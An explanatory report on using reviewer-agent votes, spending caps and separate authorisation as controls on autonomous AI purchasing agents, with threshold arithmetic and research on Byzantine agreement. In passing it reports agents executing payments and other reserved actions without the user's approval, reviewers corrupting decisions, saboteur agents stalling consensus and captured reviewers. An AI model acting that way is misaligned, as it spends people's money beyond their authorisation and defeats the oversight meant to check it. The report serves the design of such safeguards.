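# Consensus voting and spending caps as controls on autonomous AI agents

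## What are votes and spending caps meant to do?

Consensus voting and spending caps are controls on autonomous AI agents, software that now buys goods, signs up for services and changes computer systems for people and companies. Under consensus voting, other agents must vote for an action before it happens. A spending cap is a fixed limit on what an agent may spend per payment, per period or in total. Both are meant to let agents work without a person approving every step, while keeping bad actions rare and limiting the harm they do.

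An autonomous AI agent is built around a large language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools available to it, and observes the outcome. Ordinary software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's output into real actions and feeds the results back to the model. The report defines autonomy as the degree to which the agent can decide on and execute actions independently. A company can reduce an agent's autonomy by building approval checkpoints into the harness.

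Having a person approve each action works badly when there are hundreds of them, because people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this approval fatigue. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers in support of its own automated replacement for the prompts. The testers' own projects were also not at risk, so professionals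 guarding their own systems might do better.

Research from outside the company suggests the same, though. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases approval was automatic, and some of these users had switched on a mode that allows everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a command without its effect on the files.

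People do exercise judgement when asked to approve a plan rather than a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This favours saving human attention for a few decisions, a position Microsoft took in a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Other controls must then handle the remaining actions, and votes and spending caps are two candidates.

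### One purchase from proposal to record

Suppose a company's buying agent has $5,000 left in this month's budget and proposes a $4,000 purchase. Before the company pays, five other AI agents, called reviewer agents, vote on whether the purchase may go ahead.

The proposal should be a form with fixed fields (supplier, item, price, reason, refund terms) rather than prose. Reid and colleagues illustrate why with a travel-booking agent that receives a free-text request, fills the gaps with assumptions and books a business-class fare from the wrong airport, a mistake that an empty field would have stopped. The buying agent must also have no means of paying at this stage, because if it holds the card details it can skip the later steps. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approvals in automated workflows, similarly recommends that only the component that checks the approval for a software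 change should hold the credential.

Each reviewer then examines the proposal and the supporting evidence and votes to approve or refuse it. The company sets the approval threshold in advance as a k-of-n rule, meaning at least k of the n reviewers must approve. Under a three-of-five rule, the purchase goes ahead with at least three approvals.

The cap check is much simpler. Ordinary software compares the $4,000 price with the $5,000 left and sets the money aside, so another purchase proposed a minute later can draw on only $1,000. If the price were $5,500, the software would refuse the purchase even with five approvals. A company can run this check before the vote to avoid five reviews of a purchase that exceeds the balance, but it then needs to repeat the check after the vote because the balance may have changed.

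Some purchases call for escalation, in which the system suspends the action and passes the decision to a person or a higher authority. The company might want this for an unfamiliar supplier or after a three-to-two vote. The Singapore Consensus describes a process common to the major agent platforms, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a human and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also have a mode that lets the human operator change an action's parameters before it runs, so a manager could cut the $4,000 order in half instead of just approving or rejecting it.

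Just before paying, the payment component should confirm that the item, supplier and price match what the reviewers approved, and that the payment has not already been made. The system then completes the record. *Guarded Commits* ties each approval to the evidence reviewed, the policy version in force and the path the workflow took. An auditor can later use such a record to check whether the reviewers saw the final quotation or an earlier one.

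Refusal by default applies throughout, meaning that an action does not happen unless a valid approval arrives. For example, if a purchase needs approval from three of five reviewers and three of them crash, it does not go through even if the other two approve. This protects the budget, but a technical fault can delay something the company needs.

### Votes, discussions, consensus and single reviewers

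People often use "discussion", "vote" and "consensus" interchangeably, but the differences affect what a control can guarantee. A discussion is an exchange of messages about the proposal and doesn't decide anything by itself. A vote counts the agents' choices and applies a rule fixed beforehand. Consensus means that the agents hold the same decision, usually after exchanging messages. Five agents can therefore decide on the $4,000 purchase by a three-to-two vote without reaching consensus, or reach consensus through discussion without voting.

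*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares two families of decision rule. In its consensus protocols, agents work towards one shared answer until enough of them agree: more than 50% for a majority, more than 66% for a supermajority, or all of them for unanimity. In its voting protocols, agents discuss several answers and choose among them at the end. Voting did better on reasoning tasks, by 13.2%, and consensus did better on knowledge tasks, by 2.8%. The study used Llama 3 models, which are now well out of date, and its tasks were test questions with known answers, which are quite different from deciding whether to allow a payment.

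More recent results suggest that the better rule depends on model size. *L-MAD* (2026), an evaluation of agent debate on legal reasoning, found that consensus generally beat voting for larger models (30 billion parameters and up). Voting did significantly better for models of about 8 billion parameters, because small models under pressure to agree tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was flawed. Voting lets each reviewer finish its analysis independently before the count. This benefit disappears if reviewers see one another's answers first, so Reid and colleagues recommend blind voting, in which the system hides the other answers while each agent forms its initial response.

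*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) points out that adding a reviewer does not settle when its recommendation can overrule the agent entrusted with the original decision. A k-of-n rule settles this automatically, but a single reviewer's approval does not. A reviewer that can overrule the agent can correct a bad decision or corrupt a good one. In tests with two models in two synthetic domains, how often each happened varied substantially. Giving the reviewer an explicit menu of actions eliminated the corruption for one of the two models, but also made that model decline useful interventions.

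That result illustrates a trade-off in every approval rule. A false approval allows an action that should have been refused, such as spending $4,000 on software that the company already licenses. A false refusal blocks an action that should have been allowed, such as spending $4,000 to replace a broken machine that is holding up production. A stricter threshold reduces false approvals but adds false refusals. Refusal by default has the same effect because every missing vote counts as a vote against.

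### Judging the purchase and bounding its cost

Each of the five reviewers judges whether a purchase is wise, and can consider whether the company needs the item, whether the price is fair and whether the supplier is genuine. That judgment can be wrong. The cap check only compares the price with the balance, so its result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the purchase.

Votes and spending caps each cover a weakness in the other. If a forged invoice deceives all five reviewers, a working cap still limits further losses that month to $5,000. A vote alone doesn't limit the loss, since reviewers who wrongly approve $4,000 might as easily approve $400,000. But a cap allows any purchase within the limit, however foolish, so only the reviewers can stop it. The cap also has to cover all spending together. In the experiments of *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), a thousand agents each stayed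 within a separate limit, yet their total exposure reached 48 times the tolerated amount. With a shared budget that reserved money before each commitment, total exposure stayed at about half the tolerated amount.

### Where the two controls come from

Both ideas predate their use with AI. Armed forces have long required two people to act together to launch a nuclear weapon, and banks commonly ask a second employee to release a large transfer. Spending caps resemble company signing limits, under which a manager can commit the firm up to a set amount and someone more senior must approve anything larger. The closest technical precedent is cryptocurrency's multi-signature wallet, which releases funds only when at least k of n private keys have signed the transaction.

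Voting among AI agents has a separate history as a way to get better answers. *Voting-based Cooperation*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes it as a design pattern, a reusable solution to a recurring software problem. One agent drafts a response to a user, other agents vote on suggestions for improving it, and the first agent revises the draft according to the result. CSIRO lists three benefits. The vote can be fair, because the designer can count all agents equally or weight them by role. It supports accountability, because the system records which agent chose what. It also draws on the combined knowledge of several agents. The drawbacks are that particular agents may gain most of the decision rights and compromise the vote, and that voting requires extra communication.

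These benefits only partly carry over to the $4,000 purchase. CSIRO's agents choose among suggestions, so a poor choice produces a worse answer, whereas a poor choice by the five reviewers spends money. In the CSIRO pattern, the agent that drafted the response also coordinates the vote. This is harmless for a draft, but letting a buying agent collect and count the votes on its own purchase would be a serious flaw. One of CSIRO's own examples also gives some reason to doubt the claim of collective intelligence. In a comparison of human and AI voters on 24 urban projects, the AI voters tended to make uniform choices, while the humans had diverse preferences.

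### Agreement is not yet permission

Reviewer agents also differ from the human precedents in their authority. The bank's second employee can release the transfer because the bank has authorized that employee to do so. A reviewer agent has no such authority unless someone grants it, and it is easy to build a system where three approvals trigger the payment even though nobody has granted it.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, takes the strictest position on this. The book, an October preprint by an IBM architect, sets out a design called AAM/5C (Autonomic Architecture Model / 5 Capabilities), in which an agreement among agents is only a proposal and has no effect until a separate authority permits it. Goujon gives two reasons: agents can agree on something that company policy forbids, and an attacker may control one of them. The design therefore splits the path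 to action among components that cannot stand in for one another:

1. An agent proposes the act.
2. A rule engine decides, according to a policy that the company has signed cryptographically, and signs a proof of its decision.
3. A different service issues a short-lived, single-use token tied to that proof. No agent can issue or extend its own.
4. An enforcement point on the route to the payment system checks the token against the act and logs the act before passing it on. If any check fails, it rejects the act.
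5. The payment system executes.

Suppose an attacker controls all five reviewers. If the vote itself triggers payment, the attacker can take the money. In Goujon's design, the vote produces only a proposal, and a purchase that breaks the policy still fails. A purchase that the policy allows would still go through, because a rule engine can catch only what its rules express. Separating the vote from enforcement limits what a captured vote can do but doesn't make an honest vote more accurate. Goujon acknowledges that the enforcement point must also work correctly and sit on every route to action, the signing keys must stay secure, and the payment system must execute exactly what the enforcement point checked. An insider who holds a key and signs a malicious policy defeats the scheme unless other people have to sign too. The book is not peer reviewed and reports no measurements, so it is best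 read as an argument about design.

*Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control system for agents' actions, also argues that authorisation applies to individual actions and coordination to plans, and that coordination cannot replace authorisation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adopt the same principle in *MasDrift* and come closest to testing it. They wrote 600 office tasks, with no attacker involved, in which the user permits some work and reserves other actions. In one, agents validate pending vendor payments and draft a batch, but must not issue any payments until the user approves, although they have access to the payment tool. Hierarchies of agents with one level of supervisors carried out a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks, compared with 19.8% for hierarchies with three levels. Networks of peers did so in less than 1% of tasks, but completed fewer tasks.

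Xu and colleagues then had software check every pending action against the user's original request. Unauthorised actions fell in every model configuration, and task completion dropped by only 1.6 percentage points. Passing the permissions down the chain of agents instead lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. This is decent evidence for independently checking actions against the user's instruction. It is weaker evidence about votes, which the experiment did not include, and the low rate of overstepping among peers gives no reason to think a panel of reviewers would routinely overstep.

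The industry has begun to build that anchor for purchases. In early 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, an open standard that cryptographically ties an agent's purchase to a human authorisation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), which describes the standard, observes that frameworks for checking credentials have no way to judge whether an action fits what the user meant. A valid credential could show that a manager allowed the buying agent to spend $4,000 on office equipment, but the company's five reviewers would still have to judge whether this order is the equipment the manager had in mind.

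## How many approvals should an action need?

The right number of approvals depends on how often reviewers err, how many proposals are bad and how much each kind of mistake costs. Requiring all five reviewers to approve can block two good purchases in every five, even when the reviewers are fairly good. A company that can estimate those three quantities can calculate a better threshold.

### The chance that enough reviewers approve

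Suppose each of n reviewers approves a purchase with probability p, and the reviewers err independently of one another. The chance that at least k of them approve is

P(at least k of n approve) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. Each term of the sum is the chance of exactly j approvals.

If each of the five reviewers errs 10% of the time, on good and bad purchases alike, a bad purchase gets exactly three approvals 0.81% of the time (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²), four 0.045% of the time and five 0.001% of the time. A three-of-five rule therefore approves 0.86% of bad purchases. It also refuses 0.86% of good ones, because a good purchase is refused only when at least three reviewers err. Requiring unanimity cuts false approvals to 0.001%, but the panel then refuses 41% of good purchases, because all five reviewers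 are right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The drop from 10% errors to 0.86% is an instance of a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions: a group decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct, and its members err independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time, a panel of three is right 97.2% of the time and a panel of seven 99.7%. The gain is smaller with weaker reviewers; five who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority only 68% of the time.

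Of these assumptions, AI reviewers are most likely to break independence, so the figures here are best cases. Reviewers must also be right more than half the time on good purchases and on bad ones, measured separately. If only 2% of proposals are bad, a reviewer that approves everything is right 98% of the time, yet five such reviewers would let through every bad purchase. Adding weaker reviewers can also make a group less accurate. A reviewer that is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two that are each right 60% of the time, because that vote is right only 79% of the time.

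### Choosing the threshold by cost

Condorcet's theorem counts all mistakes alike, but a company usually loses more from one kind than from the other. Suppose that 2% of proposals are bad, that an executed bad one loses the whole $4,000, and that refusing a good one forgoes a benefit of $400. The expected cost of mistakes per proposal is then

0.02 × $4,000 × false approval rate + 0.98 × $400 × false refusal rate

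which simplifies to $80 times the first rate plus $392 times the second. With three approvals both rates are 0.856%, so the cost is $472 × 0.00856, or $4.04. With four approvals, false approvals fall to 0.046% but false refusals rise to 8.1%, and the cost is $0.04 + $31.93 = $31.97. If a bad purchase could cost $400,000, the $80 becomes $8,000. Three approvals then cost $68.48 + $3.36 = $71.84 and four cost $3.68 + $31.93 = $35.61.

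| Approvals needed | False approvals | False refusals | Cost per proposal, $4,000 loss | Cost per proposal, $400,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | $32.76 | $3,276 |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% | $6.70 | $652 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | **$4.04** | $71.84 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | $31.97 | **$35.61** |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | $160.53 | $160.61 |

The number of approvals an action should need depends on how much money is at stake. Before the vote, the odds are 49 to 1 that a purchase is good. Each approval multiplies those odds by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), and each refusal divides them by nine. After two approvals and three refusals, the odds are still about 5.4 to 1 in favour, so the purchase is probably good. Going ahead is still a poor bet, because the expected loss is $621 and the expected gain is $338. With three approvals and two refusals, the odds are 441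 to 1 and the expected loss falls to $9. But if $400,000 is at stake, the expected loss after the same vote is $905 against a gain of $399, so the company should require a fourth approval.

The company needs only a rough estimate of the loss. With the other figures unchanged, three approvals remain best for any loss between about $2,200 and $176,000, and four are best up to about $14.3 million. Unanimity is worth the false refusals it causes only above that. With $5,000 left in the budget, a $400,000 loss would have to come from something the cap doesn't cover, such as software that leaks customer records. The number of approvals required should therefore depend on the damage an action could do, which may have little to do with its price.

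### What changes the best threshold

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out this trade-off for firms that screen investment projects. In its model, each project is either good or bad, and a committee of n equally skilled members accepts a project if at least k of them approve it. A simple majority is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and an unscreened project is worth nothing on average. The committee should require more approvals if a larger share of projects is bad or if each bad project loses more.

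They also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number should rise more slowly than the committee's size. In the $400,000 case, the best rules are four of five, five of seven and six of nine, so the required share falls towards a simple majority. Better reviewers also bring the best rule closer to a majority. If the five reviewers erred less than about 4.7% of the time, three approvals would be enough even with $400,000 at stake. Improving the reviewers can therefore reduce false refusals as well as false approvals.

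Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested the method on language models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They estimated the models' error rates on half the items and compared thresholds on the other half. Simple majority gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing k by cost, assuming independent errors, reduced it to 52.50, and allowing for shared errors reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from taking costs into account. The study supports the method more than any particular threshold, because about half of the test items were bad and the most lopsided cost ratio was 4 to 1, whereas the $400,000 example works out at about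 20 to 1.

The rate at which reviewers approve bad purchases is the hardest figure to obtain. Among a thousand past proposals, only about 20 would be bad. If a reviewer approved two of those 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The company can narrow that range by planting bad proposals of its own, although reviewers may spot these more easily than real ones. In this example, three approvals would still be best even if every reviewer approved 30% of bad purchases instead of 10%, but the expected cost would rise from $4 to about $16.

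### When voters reason about being decisive

The calculations so far assume that each reviewer votes according to its own finding. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models unanimous juries whose members vote strategically instead. In that model, requiring unanimity may produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can even increase with the size of the jury.

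The same reasoning applies to the five reviewers. Suppose they must approve a purchase unanimously, all five want the best result for the company, and one of them finds a fault in the purchase. Its refusal matters only if the other four approve, since otherwise the purchase fails anyway. But if four reviewers with 10% error rates have approved, the odds are more than 35,000 to 1 that the purchase is good, even after counting the fault, so the fifth reviewer approves too. If all of them reason like this, an approval no longer reveals much about what the reviewer found.

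Reviewers can't all ignore every fault they find, because their approvals would then carry no information and there would be no reason to defer to them. In the strategic model's equilibrium, no reviewer gains by changing how it votes. For the $4,000 purchase, each reviewer always approves when it finds no fault and still approves about 83% of the time when it finds one. The panel then approves 43% of bad purchases and refuses 8% of good ones. If reviewers voted honestly under the same rule, the panel would approve only 0.001% of bad purchases.

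People do vote strategically to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six made a jury-like decision, and under unanimity a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' decisions differed from what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) responded to them by analyzing mistrials and communication among jurors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Coughlan's work for the point that deliberation before the vote can make strategic voting less likely. It also raises the objections that voters may be unable or unwilling to reason strategically, and that they may care about voting sincerely for its own sake.

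The argument does not apply to AI reviewers that do not vote strategically. A reviewer that sees only the proposal and the evidence, and whose instructions mention neither the threshold nor the other reviewers, cannot work out when its vote is decisive. Unanimity then performs as the formula predicts, and its main fault is that it blocks 41% of good purchases. The argument could apply again if the company tells a capable model that four others are voting and all must approve. It could also apply without strategic reasoning if the company tunes its reviewers on the panel's results under unanimity, because the tuning will tend to favour lenient reviewers over strict ones, which block so many good purchases.

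Choosing k by weighing wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals largely removes the incentive to vote strategically. Under a three-of-five rule, a reviewer that has found a fault changes the outcome only if the other four split two to two. Its refusal would then make three refusals and two approvals, and the company wants an action with that split refused. Voting honestly is therefore also the best strategy, provided that the reviewer weighs the two mistakes as the company does. Sah and Stiglitz had claimed more broadly that honest voting is a member's best strategy whatever the threshold. But they compared it only with voting against one's own finding. They didn't consider approving regardless of the finding, which is the temptation under unanimity.

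*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) gives some reason to ask reviewers for a neutral judgement and account for the harm of a false approval in the approval threshold, rather than telling reviewers about that harm and letting them adjust. Four AI code reviewers estimated probabilities under different stated penalties for errors. When one type of error was penalised ten times as heavily as the other, decisions based on estimates made with that ratio in the prompt led to higher losses than decisions based on estimates made with equal penalties. The neutral estimates still did not make a usable approval policy, since at the ten-to-one ratio they led to acceptance of at most 2.25% of the code changes.

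Unanimity can also be suspicious. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that, if a panel's judges may have been captured, an honest panel is hardest to tell from a captured one when everyone agrees. The best rule can then be to acquit when every judge votes to convict, as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, did. A company could not reasonably refuse every purchase that all five reviewers approve, because honest reviewers would approve most good purchases unanimously. But five approvals should not exempt a purchase from the remaining checks.

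### Vetoes, weights and abstentions

A veto lets one reviewer block a purchase whatever the others decide. Suppose the company keeps the three-of-five rule but gives one reviewer a veto. False approvals fall from 0.86% to 0.52%, but false refusals rise from 0.86% to 10.3%, because the panel now refuses a good purchase whenever that reviewer errs. The expected cost of mistakes rises from about $4 to $41. Giving all five reviewers a veto is the same as requiring unanimous approval.

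Vetoes make more sense for checks that almost never block a good purchase, such as whether the supplier appears on a sanctions list. If such a check refuses one good purchase in a thousand, adding it to the vote costs at most 39 cents per proposal. Ordinary software can usually look up the answer, so these checks do not need a language model.

Weighted votes let a company rely more on its better reviewers, and the odds calculation gives the weights. An approval multiplies the odds by 99 if the reviewer has a 1% error rate, by 9 if the rate is 10%, and by only 2.3 if it is 30%. Each reviewer's weight is the logarithm of that factor, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Li and Hai give the threshold rule for equally skilled, independent reviewers in the same logarithmic form. Compared with the reviewer with a 10% error rate, the one with a 1% rate should have about twice the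 weight, and the one with a 30% rate about 0.4 times. In the earlier panel of one strong reviewer and two weak ones, weighting would let the strong reviewer outvote the other two and restore the 90% accuracy.

An approval and a refusal from the same reviewer can also deserve different weights. A fraud checker that misses half of all frauds but almost never raises a false alarm provides weak evidence when it approves and strong evidence when it refuses. A veto lets one refusal outweigh any number of approvals, which is fully justified only if the reviewer never refuses a good purchase. These weights depend on measured error rates, so equal votes may be safer when there is little data. A heavily weighted reviewer is also a more attractive target for an attacker.

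Abstentions need a rule in advance, because a reviewer may crash or lack the evidence to decide. If abstentions count as refusals and two of the five reviewers fail, a three-of-five rule requires all three remaining reviewers to approve, and false refusals rise to 27%. Accepting two approvals out of three would bring the rates of false refusals and false approvals to 2.8% each. But a rule that automatically relaxes the threshold gives an attacker a reason to silence reviewers, and in the worst case a single remaining vote could decide. A company could set a minimum number of votes and call a replacement reviewer if too few are cast.

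When a reviewer abstains because the evidence is thin, the company learns something about the purchase, which it usually doesn't when a reviewer crashes. If such abstentions are more common for bad purchases, they should count partly against the purchase. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) keeps "no consensus" separate from right and wrong answers. A similar outcome for purchases would let the company get more evidence or ask a person when too few reviewers give an opinion, rather than recording a refusal.

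### Paying for the reviews

Five reviewers require five model calls for every proposal, and the benefit of each extra reviewer shrinks quickly. In the $4,000 example, the expected cost of mistakes is $47.20 with one reviewer, $13.22 with two approvals out of three, $4.04 with three out of five and $1.29 with four out of seven. The sixth and seventh reviewers together save $2.75 per proposal, so they are worth adding only if a review costs less than about $1.38. Sah and Stiglitz find that, in general, costlier reviews call for a smaller committee and fewer approvals, with the committee size falling by more than the number of approvals.

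For small purchases, even five reviews can be too many. If 2% of proposals are bad and each bad purchase loses $40, approving everything without review loses an average of 80 cents per proposal. Five reviews at 20 cents each would cost $1 per proposal, which is more than they could save.

Calling the reviewers one at a time saves money because the system can stop once the remaining votes can't change the result. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives such a stopping rule for votes among language-model answers and shows that it produces the same outcome as the full vote. With the five reviewers and a three-of-five rule, the system can stop after three calls for 73% of proposals, and it makes 3.3 calls on average instead of five. The reviewers still don't need to see one another's votes when they are called in sequence.

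If approval must be unanimous, the system can stop at the first refusal. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that this doesn't change the chance of acceptance, so good proposals are still wrongly refused just as often, and any new attempt requires more calls. Stopping early also saves little when most proposals are good, because a good purchase takes 4.1 calls on average, compared with 1.1 for a bad one. One-at-a-time review is also slower, which matters if the company needs the item urgently.

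A more flexible rule keeps collecting votes until one side leads by a set number. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses it to choose among a language model's answers at each step of a very long task. The lead needed to keep the whole task reliable grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If reviewers err 10% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to 0.14% and takes 3.7 calls on average, so it is more accurate than always asking five reviewers and uses fewer calls. However, a contested purchase may need more than five reviewers, and the rule relies on every new vote being independent. Asking the same model again is an easy way to get more votes, but in Li and Hai's data a majority of three votes from one model was barely better than a single vote.

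## Can AI agents reach agreement at all?

AI agents can often agree, but not reliably enough for a company to make its payments depend on their agreement. In one test of small models, groups of honest agents with no reason to disagree settled on a common number in fewer than half of the runs. Newer models do much better on simple questions but still often fail on harder ones. A k-of-n vote avoids this problem because software counts the votes and no reviewer has to adopt another's view. Agreement matters when a company lets its reviewers talk until they agree, or when agents from several companies must make a decision without a vote counter they all trust.

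### The Byzantine agreement problem

In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared agreement among unreliable computers to the problem of Byzantine generals who surround a city and must all attack or all retreat, though some may be traitors. A Byzantine agent is a group member that may behave arbitrarily, through malfunction or malice. It can stay silent, lie, or send different messages to different members.

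Conflicting messages cause most of the difficulty in reaching agreement. Suppose reviewers X, Y and Z exchange votes directly, and Z is Byzantine. Z tells X that it approves the $4,000 purchase but tells Y that it refuses. When Y reports Z's refusal to X, X cannot tell whether Z gave two answers or Y is lying. With a fourth, honest reviewer, the three honest ones can share what Z told each of them and all follow the majority of the same three reports.

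In general, a group of N agents can guarantee agreement despite B Byzantine members only if N ≥ 3B + 1. Five reviewers can therefore withstand one Byzantine member, but withstanding two takes seven. The condition relaxes if agents sign their messages, since one agent could then show another the refusal that a third signed. As Anand and Pappas (2026) point out in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, the condition only establishes that a suitable procedure exists. A group of language models following a prompt may not find it.

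A group can fail by finishing with an invalid result or by stalling. The result is invalid if, for example, the group settles on a supplier that no honest reviewer proposed, or stops while its members still hold different decisions. The group stalls if it reaches no decision in the time allowed. An invalid result can cost the company money immediately, while stalling leaves the money unspent but can delay something the company needs.

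### A number game with nothing at stake

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer at ETH Zurich measured both kinds of failure in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026). In their game, each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a short justification, reads a summary of what they sent, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Consensus is valid if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent gains from any particular number, and each is told to help the group converge.

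Ordinary programs could easily reach valid consensus after one exchange, because every agent sees the same list of numbers and could apply a rule such as "take the lowest number". The language models reached it in only 41.6% of 600 runs in which every agent was honest. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Across both models, it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

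Merely warning Qwen3-14B agents that some of them might be malicious lowered the rate of valid consensus from 75.4% of runs to 59.1% and made runs take about twice as long. But the prompt without the warning also assured the agents that everyone was honest and told them to trust one another, which may explain part of the gap.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four real saboteurs, agents instructed to prevent agreement, to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. They ran each combination 25 times. A single saboteur made consensus collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and invalid results remained rare. In theory, eight honest agents can cope with up to three saboteurs. These saboteurs also had to send everyone the same message, which should have made them easier to resist.

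The game's design made stalling likely, though. The saboteurs' instructions counted a timeout as a win, and their votes counted towards the two-thirds needed to stop. If three or four of them voted to continue, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. The rarity of invalid results therefore should not reassure a company much. A thief who wants the $4,000 paid would try to steer the group rather than stall it, and this game would count the result as valid if an honest agent had started with that number.

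### Discarding the extremes

Anand and Pappas tested an older remedy in a similar game with 15 honest agents. The agents used Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and faced saboteurs that pushed the numbers towards both ends of the range. Any number shared by all honest agents counted as valid, so the agreement rates are not directly comparable with those from ETH Zurich. In theory, 15 honest agents can cope with seven saboteurs, but in ten-run tests at the standard setting, agreement fell from 70% without saboteurs to 10% with two and 30% with four. With six saboteurs, the group never agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

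The remedy is a filter that sorts the numbers an agent receives and discards the B highest and B lowest before the agent chooses its next one. Suppose the five reviewers estimate a fair price for the item, and the company wants protection against one Byzantine reviewer. The estimates are:

$3,800, $3,900, $4,000, $4,200, $9,000

The five estimates average $4,980, which makes a price of $4,000 look cheap. With B = 1, the filter discards $3,800 and $9,000, and the remaining three average $4,033. One honest estimate is lost because the filter removes estimates by rank, without identifying which are false. But a false estimate above every honest one must be among the B highest, so the filter always removes it, and it likewise removes any false estimate below every honest one.

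With the filter, agreement rose to nearly 100%, even with more saboteurs than the theory allows for. The theoretical limit applies to the worst possible saboteurs, whereas these didn't know about the filter and proposed the extreme values it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur proposing moderate values could evade it. If the Byzantine reviewer says $4,100 instead of $9,000, the filter doesn't remove its figure. The reviewer can't move the panel outside the range of the honest estimates, but it might prevent agreement by changing its figure every round.

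A company would rarely know B, the number of saboteurs, but it can set the filter for a high estimate. When the filter was set for six saboteurs and only zero, two or four were present, the agents agreed in all 30 runs. Even without saboteurs, the filter raised agreement from 60% to 100%, so part of its benefit may come from giving the agents a narrower list. The filter can help reviewers settle on a price or a risk score, but it doesn't help with a yes-or-no vote, because discarding one approval and one refusal doesn't change which side has the majority.

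### Choosing without a leader

Many systems designed to withstand Byzantine agents appoint a leader, which proposes an answer for the others to vote on. If the proposal fails, another agent becomes leader and the process starts again. Several corrupt leaders in a row can delay the group for a long time, since every new round requires more calls to slow language models. A mediocre proposal can also win because it is the only one available.

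*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes a leaderless system called DecentLLMs. Worker agents answer a question in parallel without communicating. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A corrupt evaluator's extreme scores shift this point much less than they would shift an average. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

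In simulations, DecentLLMs' evaluators took about 221 seconds to decide regardless of how many agents were Byzantine, while leader-based designs took longer with each additional corrupt leader. DecentLLMs also answered 71 of 100 test questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a majority vote. The comparison favors DecentLLMs because Jo and Park assumed that the leader would offer the weakest answer that could still win enough votes. In a test on a single question with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer when there were also up to six corrupt evaluators, but chose a corrupt worker's answer when there were seven.

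For purchases, DecentLLMs is better suited to choosing among several quotations than to deciding whether to approve a single one. It selects the answer with the highest score, so it would pick the best of ten bad offers unless the company also set a minimum score.

### Newer models and more realistic decisions

Both number games used small models, and neither gave the agents anything to disagree about. Stronger models do well on simple choices. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 honest agents to settle on 0 or 1 while talking only to their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, compared with 69% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 67% for Llama 4 Scout. Approving or refusing a purchase is also more like choosing between 0 and 1 than choosing among 51 numbers.

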